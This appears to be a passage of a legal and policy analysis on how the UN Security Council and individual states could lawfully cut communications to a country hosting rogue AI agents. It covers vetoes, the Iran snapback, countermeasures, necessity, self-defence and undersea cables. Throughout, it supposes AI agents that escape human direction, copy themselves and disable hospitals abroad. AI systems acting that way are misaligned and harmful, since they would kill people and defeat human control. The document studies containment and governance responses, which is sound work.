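*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from the Security Council procedure website SCProcedure, counted 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the three cast in September and October but would miss any others cast since April. It also leaves out two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General that official records do not attribute to anyone.

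| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Since 1990 | Latest veto counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 44 | October 2026, Western Sahara |
| United States | 94 | 27 | September 2025, Gaza |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | December 1989, Panama |
| China | 23 | 20 | September 2026, experts on Iran sanctions |
| France | 18 | 0 | December 1989, Panama |
| **Total** | **323** | **91** | |

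Vetoes have become more common. Permanent members cast 36 in the 25 years to 2014 and 47 in the following ten. In 2024 they defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986. China has not vetoed anything alone since 1999, but Russia often does. When Russia blocked the American draft on Western Sahara in October 2026, China abstained, according to the independence movement's representative quoted in Europa Press' *El Frente Polisario celebra el veto ruso a la propuesta de resolución* (2026). A host that counts on Russia's protection may therefore be safer than one that counts on China's, although two decades of votes on other subjects are weak evidence of how either would vote on rogue agents.

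Russia's veto of 28 March 2024 shows how a permanent member can weaken a measure the Council has already adopted. A panel of experts had investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea for 14 years, but the Council had to renew its mandate every year. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records thirteen votes for renewal, with China abstaining, so Russia's vote alone ended the panel. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. Russia would have needed a new resolution to lift them, which the United States could have vetoed.

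The Council would face the same choice about the end date of an isolation order. If the order expired after 14 days unless the Council renewed it, as in the illustrative text for case B, a permanent member that had abstained from the first vote could end the cut by vetoing the renewal, even if the agents were still running. If the order had no end date, one permanent member could keep a population cut off long after the danger had passed. A period of perhaps 30 days, with reconnection as soon as inspectors certify that the agents are gone, would reduce both risks, but the permanent members would then argue about who appoints the inspectors.

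### What the General Assembly could do

The General Assembly created the Uniting for Peace procedure in November 1950 to get around Soviet vetoes on Korea. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call an Assembly session by a procedural vote, which no one can veto, or a majority of UN members can call one. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours, and a recommendation needs a two-thirds majority of those voting.

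The General Assembly can act fairly quickly after a veto. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the Assembly condemned the invasion on 2 March. But five days may be too long when dealing with agents that can copy themselves, and the Assembly could only recommend isolation, so no state would have to comply.

The closest precedent is from May 1951, when the Assembly recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and strategic goods to China and North Korea. Western governments largely did so, but the Soviet bloc did not. The embargo could still slow Chinese purchases, but isolating a host would probably fail if that many states refused to take part. Even more might refuse today. AsiaOne's *On invasion anniversary, UN says Ukraine cannot be divided* reports that an Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine passed on 24 February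 2026 with 107 votes in favour, 12 against and 51 abstentions. With the same votes, a recommendation to isolate a host would pass easily, but without the support of 86 of the UN's 193 members.

The Assembly would be more useful in case A. After Britain and France vetoed drafts on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force that entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent. It could similarly set up a technical mission to help a willing host regain control of its data centres. The Assembly's practice in this area has become topical again since Russia's October veto ended the mission in Western Sahara. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* identifies three ways to respond in the earlier precedents.

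Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Members that cast a veto do not have to explain it, though all have spoken so far. When Russia and China vetoed the panel on Iran sanctions in September 2026, the Assembly met on the tenth working day. China's representative said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong" and blamed the dispute on the United States, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

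A debate like this does not override the veto. If a permanent member vetoed isolation, the debate could still help other governments compare that member's reasons with the technical evidence before deciding how to act. There is little sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes, given how many were cast in 2024.

### Promises of restraint and claims that a veto is unlawful

In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and 107 states have supported the proposal. A separate code of conduct, which 130 states have joined, commits them not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Among the permanent members, only France supports the proposal, and only France and Britain back the code. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so the permanent members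 that support these pledges are the ones least likely to use the veto.

The pledges would also rarely cover rogue agents. Genocide and the other listed crimes require a human perpetrator, so agents that shut down hospitals without anyone's instructions may kill many people without anyone committing a listed crime. Supporters could draft a new pledge for AI systems outside human control, but they would probably have to keep the word "credible", which Britain insisted on for the existing code. A permanent member protecting the host could then argue that the evidence against the host was not credible.

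Some lawyers argue that a veto can be illegal. Jennifer Trahan, an American legal scholar, argues that a permanent member breaks international law if it blocks action against atrocity crimes. In her view, the veto comes from the Charter, so its use must respect peremptory norms, treaties such as the Genocide Convention, and the Charter's purposes. Security Council Report notes that other lawyers doubt that permanent members have a legal duty not to block such action. One of them points out that governments worded their 2005 commitment to protect populations from atrocities so that it would not oblige the Council to act.

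Trahan's argument is hard to extend to agents because no treaty obliges states to stop a rogue AI. Even if a veto were unlawful, someone would have to decide to disregard it. The sponsors might claim that the vote should count as an abstention and that the draft had passed, but the protector and many of the governments expected to cut their links would reject that claim. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but this usually takes more than a year and the opinion would not bind the Council. An opinion obtained before an emergency would be more useful.

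Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States wanted the UN's sanctions to return if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure into resolution 2231, now known as the snapback, which changed what the Council would vote on:

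1. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of serious non-performance by Iran.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Under this procedure, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in step 2. Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting against the resolution, because the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted it.

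Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the process by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

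Iran, Russia and China deny that this was valid. They argue that the three European governments did not follow the agreement's dispute procedure, and that the United States had wrecked the agreement by leaving it in 2018. They also say that the sanctions ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. That last argument works only if the sanctions had not already returned three weeks earlier, so the dispute depends on whether the European notification was valid, which no court has decided. Who may use the snapback procedure was also disputed in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger it two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen Council members objected, and the Council's president took no action.

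The dispute has made the restored sanctions much harder to enforce. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee responsible for them had no chair more than nine months into 2026 and could not work. China and Russia rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which had eleven votes in favour and two against. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. That may well be right in law, but a permanent member that can no longer veto sanctions on a state it protects can still obstruct their enforcement.

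### A similar design for rogue agents

The Council could agree now on a communications cut that would start later without another vote. For example, it could decide that all states must interrupt communications with a country for 72 hours if a standing group of experts confirms that rogue agents there are causing serious harm abroad and the country does not stop them within a few hours. Extending the cut would need a normal resolution. The permanent members would be giving up their veto for three days at most, which would give engineers time to act while limiting the harm from a mistake.

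This would be a much bigger step than the Iranian snapback, which restored known sanctions against a named country that had accepted the procedure. The future host would be unknown and might never have accepted such a procedure. The Council would also be letting others decide when a general finding about AI applied to a particular country. It already lets committees decide whose assets to freeze, but those committees consist of Council members and normally decide by consensus. Letting experts decide to isolate a country would invite the objection that the Council had given away a judgement the Charter assigns to it.

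A permanent member might accept this because it could be the victim. A government that does not know whether the agents will attack it or run in its own data centres has some reason to prefer a rule that works quickly for everyone. Advance agreement would also let carriers and hospitals prepare, which they cannot do if the Council writes the order during the emergency. In 2015 Russia and China accepted a procedure that took away their power to protect Iran, probably because they valued the agreement more than that power and the procedure would not be used against them.

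The United States and China might well be targets, because so much large-scale AI computing is on their territory. Neither is likely to let a group of experts disconnect that computing, even for three days. Russia and China would also remember that three European governments used the snapback over their objections in 2025. The Council could exempt the permanent members' own territory. This would leave case D unsolved and look unfair to other states, but it would cover case C, where a permanent member protects another country.

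The permanent members would be more likely to agree to a narrower version, in which they authorise in advance only the blocking of traffic to and from named data centres and keep their veto over isolating a whole country. They would risk much less, since a mistaken trigger would cut off only a few companies' foreign connections for three days. This version would help only if the experts found the agents before they had spread beyond those data centres, and China or Russia could still declare the trigger invalid and tell its carriers to keep the links open.

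## What states may lawfully do without the Council

A state can usually stop exchanging traffic with the host state without anyone's permission, because closing its own end of a link breaks no obligation. It needs a legal justification if a treaty requires it to provide the service, or if it wants to act inside the host state or cut a cable at sea. The host state's consent is the safest justification. Without consent, a state would have to rely on countermeasures, necessity or self-defence, all of which are hard to apply to agents that nobody directs.

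The conditions for consent, countermeasures and necessity come mainly from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the Commission's articles in December 2001 but has not turned them into a treaty. Courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds all states.

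### The host's consent

In case A, where the host government asks for help, it can consent to acts that would otherwise violate its rights. It could let foreign engineers disable its routers, or let a foreign navy cut a cable in its waters. The consent must be free and come from someone with authority to speak for the state, so the owner of a data centre could not give it.

Assisting states must stay within the limits of the host state's consent, and the host can withdraw it. Congo let Ugandan troops operate on its territory in the 1990s and later withdrew its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the withdrawal required no particular formalities. A host could similarly agree to 72 hours of isolation, with hospitals exempt, and end it early.

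A government that asks other states to isolate it needs a way to withdraw the request. Agents inside a ministry's computers might also forge a request for isolation or a message cancelling one. Other states could confirm either message in person with the government's ambassador, who could also be authorized to end the isolation.

Consent covers only the host state's own rights. It does not excuse harm to a neighbour that depends on the host's cables, or release the host from its human rights duties to its own population.

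### Retorsion and trade agreements

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador or ending aid. A state that uses it does not have to show that the host did anything wrong. A state that ends its own communications service with the host is engaging in retorsion if no treaty requires it to provide that service. The ITU Constitution lets members suspend service, provided they give notice.

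Trade agreements are more likely to contain a promise. The World Trade Organization's services agreement requires each member to give other members' companies access to its public telecommunications networks for the services it has agreed to open up. However, a member may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreted the same words in the agreement on goods, after Ukraine complained about Russian limits on transit. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, but that Russia could mostly judge what was necessary, provided it acted in good faith. If agents were attacking hospitals from a country that refused to stop them, that would probably count as an emergency.

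Older treaties can have stricter security exceptions. In May 1985 the United States banned trade with Nicaragua despite their 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but did not let the state taking them decide what was necessary. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found no evidence that the ban was necessary and held that it breached the treaty. A government planning to cut its links should therefore check its old treaties with the host, because an otherwise lawful cut would breach a treaty without a usable exception.

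### Countermeasures and the duty the host must have broken

A countermeasure is a non-forcible and otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. A state could justify breaching a trade agreement this way, and possibly sending a remote command to block traffic at the other state's border routers, but only if the other state has already broken an obligation.

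The most likely obligation comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. In October 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

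Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply this duty to AI. In their account, a state breaches it if the state knew or should have known about harmful acts coming from its territory, including those of private people, and did not take the steps it reasonably could.

A victim state could largely settle whether the host knew about the attacks by sending it evidence of them and the locations of the data centres. If the host then refused to act, as in case B, it would probably be in breach. A host that did everything it could but failed to stop the attacks would not be in breach, so countermeasures against it would be unlawful.

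Governments disagree on whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. According to Coco and Dias, Finland, France and the Netherlands describe it as an obligation. Israel and New Zealand have been more doubtful, partly because UN expert reports say only that states "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory.

### Whether the duty covers agents nobody directs

The wording of *Corfu Channel* seems to assume that someone is using the territory. Somebody had laid the mines in that case, though the Court could not identify who. The examples in Coco and Dias mostly involve governments, companies or other people using AI for their own purposes. A host state could argue that its territory is not being used by anyone when AI agents act without human direction.

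The duty probably still applies. It depends on what the host knew and could have done, and the Court did not need to identify the culprit. Coco and Dias say that states may be liable for failing to prevent or stop harm from AI even if no individual can be held accountable for the malfunction. It would also be odd if the host had to stop a criminal from running the agents but could leave the same machines running once the criminal loses control of them.

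A related rule, the no-harm principle, applies regardless of who is acting. It requires states to prevent significant harm from crossing their borders, even if the harm comes from a lawful activity. The leading example is a 1941 arbitration about fumes that drifted into the United States from a smelter in Canada. According to Coco and Dias, the risk of such harm alone can trigger this duty, but a state breaches it only when harm has occurred and it has failed to compensate the victim. That makes the principle a poor basis for stopping agents quickly. CCDCOE also points out that a state may owe compensation for such harm without having acted unlawfully, in which case other states would have no breach to answer with a countermeasure.

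These arguments would matter less if the host's own government had deployed the agents. Nuno Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher at Leeds Beckett University, argues that states are responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of AI cyber tools they deploy, even if they did not intend them. The victim could then rely on the host's own actions as well as its failure to stop the agents.

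### The conditions for a countermeasure

Under Article 49 of the Commission's text, an injured state may take countermeasures only against the responsible state, and only to make that state comply with its obligations. The injured state must act, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume its own obligations later. Switching off a carrier's equipment meets this condition, but permanently wiping the software on the host's routers would be hard to reconcile with it.

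The injured state must first call on the host to comply. It should also give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, but the Commission's articles let a state skip this second step if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. In 2018 Britain went further and said it would not always have to give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation. If agents could copy themselves in hours, a short demand followed by an immediate cut would probably meet these requirements.

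Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. In 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube along a shared stretch of the river, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Cutting off a state's communications would affect far more people than the officials who refused to shut down the data centres. It would be easier to defend if the agents were killing people abroad than if they were stealing passwords, and if a narrower block had already failed.

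Countermeasures may not involve force or breach obligations to protect fundamental human rights, and they must stop once the host complies. A host that had refused to act might later do all it could and still fail to stop the agents. Its breach would then be over while the danger continued, and the injured state would need the host's consent or another legal ground to keep acting.

It is unclear whether states that the agents have not harmed may also take countermeasures. The Commission left this open in Article 54. Estonia said in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim of a cyber operation, but France rejected the idea the same year. The disagreement might matter little in practice, because agents causing harm worldwide would injure many states. Each of those states could take countermeasures on its own behalf, and the others could still end their own service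 as retorsion.

### Necessity

Necessity is the best fit for a danger that is nobody's fault, because it does not require the host to have broken any obligation. It can excuse an unlawful act if:

- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole;
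- the state relying on it did not contribute to the emergency.

Hungary relied on necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The Court accepted that these were essential interests, but it found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that relied on a forecast of what agents might do would have the same problem with uncertainty. Evidence that the agents had already disabled hospitals and were spreading to others would be much stronger.

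A closer parallel is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification at the time, but no state protested, and the Commission later discussed the case as an example of necessity. Like the agents, the oil was dangerous without anyone directing it. But Britain destroyed an abandoned wreck, whereas isolating a state would affect millions of people.

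Isolating a whole country would therefore usually fail the second condition. Necessity is more plausible for a narrow act, such as remotely disabling one data centre's connection for a few hours. A government whose own company had built the agents might be unable to plead necessity if weak regulation had contributed to their escape. A state that acts out of necessity may still owe compensation.

### Self-defence

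Article 51 of the Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that it also covers an imminent attack. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice said that the scale and effects of an operation determine whether it is an armed attack. An operation in which agents caused many deaths by shutting down hospitals might meet that test, but stealing data would not.

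Identifying who carried out the attack is harder. States that use force against armed groups abroad sometimes rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim state may act on another state's territory without its consent if the host state will not or cannot stop the group. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds the argument, explicit or implied, in South Africa's operation in Zambia in 1980, Turkey's in Iraq in 1996 and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The United States and several allies support the doctrine. Many other governments think it lets powerful states violate the sovereignty of weaker ones.

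Terranova expects states to apply the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to groups that attack with AI. She worries that poor countries would suffer most because they are the least able to stop such attacks. Her main proposal is to drop "unable", so that a state could not use force on the territory of a government that was willing to act but lacked the means. This would protect a host state that was trying and failing to stop the agents, but victim states could not use force there in self-defence, even while the agents were still killing people.

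All her examples involve organised groups of people. To use the doctrine against rogue agents, a state would have to show that an armed attack can occur without a human attacker. Nobody calls a wildfire that crosses a border an armed attack, however many people it kills. Agents differ from wildfires because they can choose targets and break into them, but that may not be enough if no person or government is behind the attack. No court appears to have decided the point. A government that bombed a data centre on this basis would take a serious legal risk and could start a war.

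Even when self-defence applies, force must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately. If carriers could contain the agents by switching off equipment in their own countries, bombing would be hard to justify as necessary.

### The grounds applied to three acts

States could end their own service, press a third country's carriers to do the same, or act directly on the host's cables and networks. The table shows how far each legal ground covers these actions.

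| Ground | Ending one's own service | Pressing a third country's carriers | Cutting a cable or disabling networks inside the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Lawful towards the host | Does not bind the third country | Lawful towards the host, within the agreed limits |
| **Retorsion** | Lawful if no treaty promises the service | Covers requests and refusing one's own business | Not available |
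| **Countermeasures** | Can excuse breaching a treaty with a host that broke its duty | Only if the third country has also broken the law | Might excuse a reversible operation without force |
| **Necessity** | Can excuse breaching a treaty if nothing else would work | Hard to show | Might excuse a narrow, brief operation |
| **Self-defence** | Not needed | Not available for economic pressure | Only for an armed attack, and doubtful without a human attacker |

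### Pressing a third country's carriers

If a neighbour kept one fibre line to the host open, the United States could ask or pay the neighbour to close it. It could also tell American carriers to stop exchanging traffic with any company that still served the host. This would be retorsion if no treaty required those exchanges, and it might work because a small carrier depends more on the large networks than they do on it.

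Giving orders to the foreign carrier would be more controversial. If Washington threatened to fine the carrier for conduct entirely outside the United States, the carrier's own government could object that Washington had no jurisdiction. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on other countries, so a carrier could face a penalty whether or not it complied.

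The neighbour might also complain of unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state on a matter it is free to decide for itself. Telecommunications policy is normally such a matter. But if the neighbour knows that its line is carrying attacks and could block them, it may be breaching the *Corfu Channel* duty itself. The neighbour would then find it harder to argue that it was free to keep the line open, and the victims could take countermeasures against it as well.

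### Cutting a cable

In peacetime, the main treaties protect undersea cables. Floyd's *The Targeting of Undersea Communications Cables* traces the rules from an 1884 convention to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both require states to make it a crime to damage a cable deliberately. They exempt people who break a cable to save their own lives or ships, but not a navy trying to protect hospitals on land.

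Cutting a cable also affects its owners and the state at the other end. If a French warship cut a cable between the host and Kenya, neither the host's consent nor a right to take countermeasures against the host would excuse the harm to Kenya or to the cable's owners. France would need Kenya's agreement, and if Kenya agreed, Kenya could instead have the cable switched off at its own landing station.

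The law of war is more permissive. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's cables at Manila, which Spanish forces were using. In 1923 an arbitral tribunal held that this was lawful and that the United States owed the company no compensation. Floyd finds that cables still have no special protection in wartime. But an attacker may target a cable only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and cutting it would bring a definite military advantage. A state could not use these rules just by calling the emergency a war. It is also doubtful that agents working for no army are taking part in military action.

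Cable cuts are also easy to make and slow to repair. Floyd recounts how American sailors in 1898 used improvised grappling hooks to find cables off Puerto Rico and cut four of the five. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's cable in January 2022, the nearest repair ship was 2,900 miles away, and the country had no reliable internet or telephone service for five weeks. A break off West Africa in 2018 left Mauritania offline for two days and reduced capacity in nine other countries. A physical cut is therefore a poor countermeasure, because the state that made it could not quickly undo it.

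### Disabling networks inside the host

*Corfu Channel* also limits what a victim can do on the host's territory. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, saying it needed the evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had broken its own duty. A state therefore could not send engineers into the host's data centres just because the host had failed to act.

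Disabling a router from abroad is less intrusive, but it probably still needs a justification. As CCDCOE reports, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it makes equipment stop working. They could not agree on how serious the loss must be, though some suggested that the equipment should at least need its operating system reinstalled. France is stricter and treats any unauthorised entry by a state into French systems as a violation.

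The legal justification for such an operation would be strongest in case B. The victim state could demand that the host shut down named data centres. If the host refused, the victim could block the centres' traffic as a countermeasure, using a command it could reverse. It would have to avoid routers that hospitals also used, and stop when the host complied. If the host was doing its best but would not consent to the operation, the victim could rely only on necessity, which has stricter conditions.

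### The Special Rapporteur's objection

In *Unilateral sanctions in the cyberworld*, Douhan (2022), then the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, argues that most pressure of this kind is illegal. She writes that any claim that states have authorisation to impose "cybersanctions" is "not grounded in international law". In her view, a measure that the Security Council has not authorised is lawful only if it qualifies as retorsion or a countermeasure.

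She defines retorsion and countermeasures narrowly. Retorsion must not breach any obligation, including human rights obligations, and countermeasures require proof that the target state controlled the harmful cyber operation. States may not base sanctions on classified intelligence, which could rule out much of the evidence about rogue agents. States also may not go beyond a Council resolution to enforce it without clear additional authorisation.

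Her strongest argument is that blocking access to satellites, the internet or software affects everyone in the target country, which she regards as discrimination based on nationality and a violation of rights to information, education, health and possibly life. She argues that no good intention can justify targeting a whole population, even indirectly. Existing sanctions do some of this harm. Syria reported that it could not buy American software for scanners and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. At least 300 companies had restricted Iranian users by July 2020, and the software platform GitHub needed two years to obtain an American licence to serve Iran fully.

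Six governments answered Douhan's call for evidence: Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. All six were under foreign sanctions, which is a reason to check their figures but not to reject her legal argument.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it wishes, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar import quota by 90 per cent, and later banned trade with it. Nicaragua argued that these measures together were unlawful intervention. The Court disagreed, although it found that the trade ban broke the friendship treaty between the two countries. The case concerned trade, but the same reasoning supports a state's freedom to stop carrying another country's communications traffic.

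The ruling is of limited use here because the Court dealt with the economic measures in a few lines. A complete communications cut would also be more coercive than the trade ban, under which people in Nicaragua could still telephone relatives abroad. But its purpose would be to contain the agents, and a host state may not let its territory be used to attack other countries.

Douhan's human rights condition depends on whether a state that ends its own service owes duties to people abroad. According to CCDCOE, most of the Tallinn experts thought such duties arise only when a state has physical control over a person or territory. A minority thought control over people's ability to exercise the right in question was enough. A government that ends its own service probably owes people abroad no treaty duty under the majority view, but under the minority view it would have to show that the cut was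 necessary and proportionate.

Her control test is also too strict if the host's breach is its own failure to act. Under the Commission's articles, a state can break the law by "an action or omission", and a host that ignores clear evidence of agents in its data centres commits an omission, whether or not it controls the agents. So her objection does not prevent states from closing their own links, though it adds to the case for humanitarian exemptions.

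### When the host is a permanent member

In case D, the host has the same duties as any other state, and others may act against it on the same legal grounds. Its veto in the Security Council does not make a countermeasure against it unlawful.

The veto does affect what happens afterwards. The right of self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, so a host that vetoed those measures would also prevent the Council from ending its victims' right. The host could also block enforcement of a judgment by the International Court of Justice. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a draft calling for full compliance with the Nicaragua judgment. A victim might not get a judgment at all, since Britain is the only permanent member that accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

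The host's size can also change the legal result. If the agents were in American data centres, isolating the United States would cut off hospitals and banks around the world from records they keep there. This would make the isolation harder to defend as proportionate, and the harm to the international community as a whole would probably rule out a plea of necessity. Blocking only the affected data centres would be much easier to justify.

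The other differences are practical. A permanent member can retaliate by withholding cloud services, chips or trade, and all five have nuclear weapons. If the agents had already attacked a small country's hospitals, that country might do better to block the addresses the agents were using and press the host government to shut down the machines.
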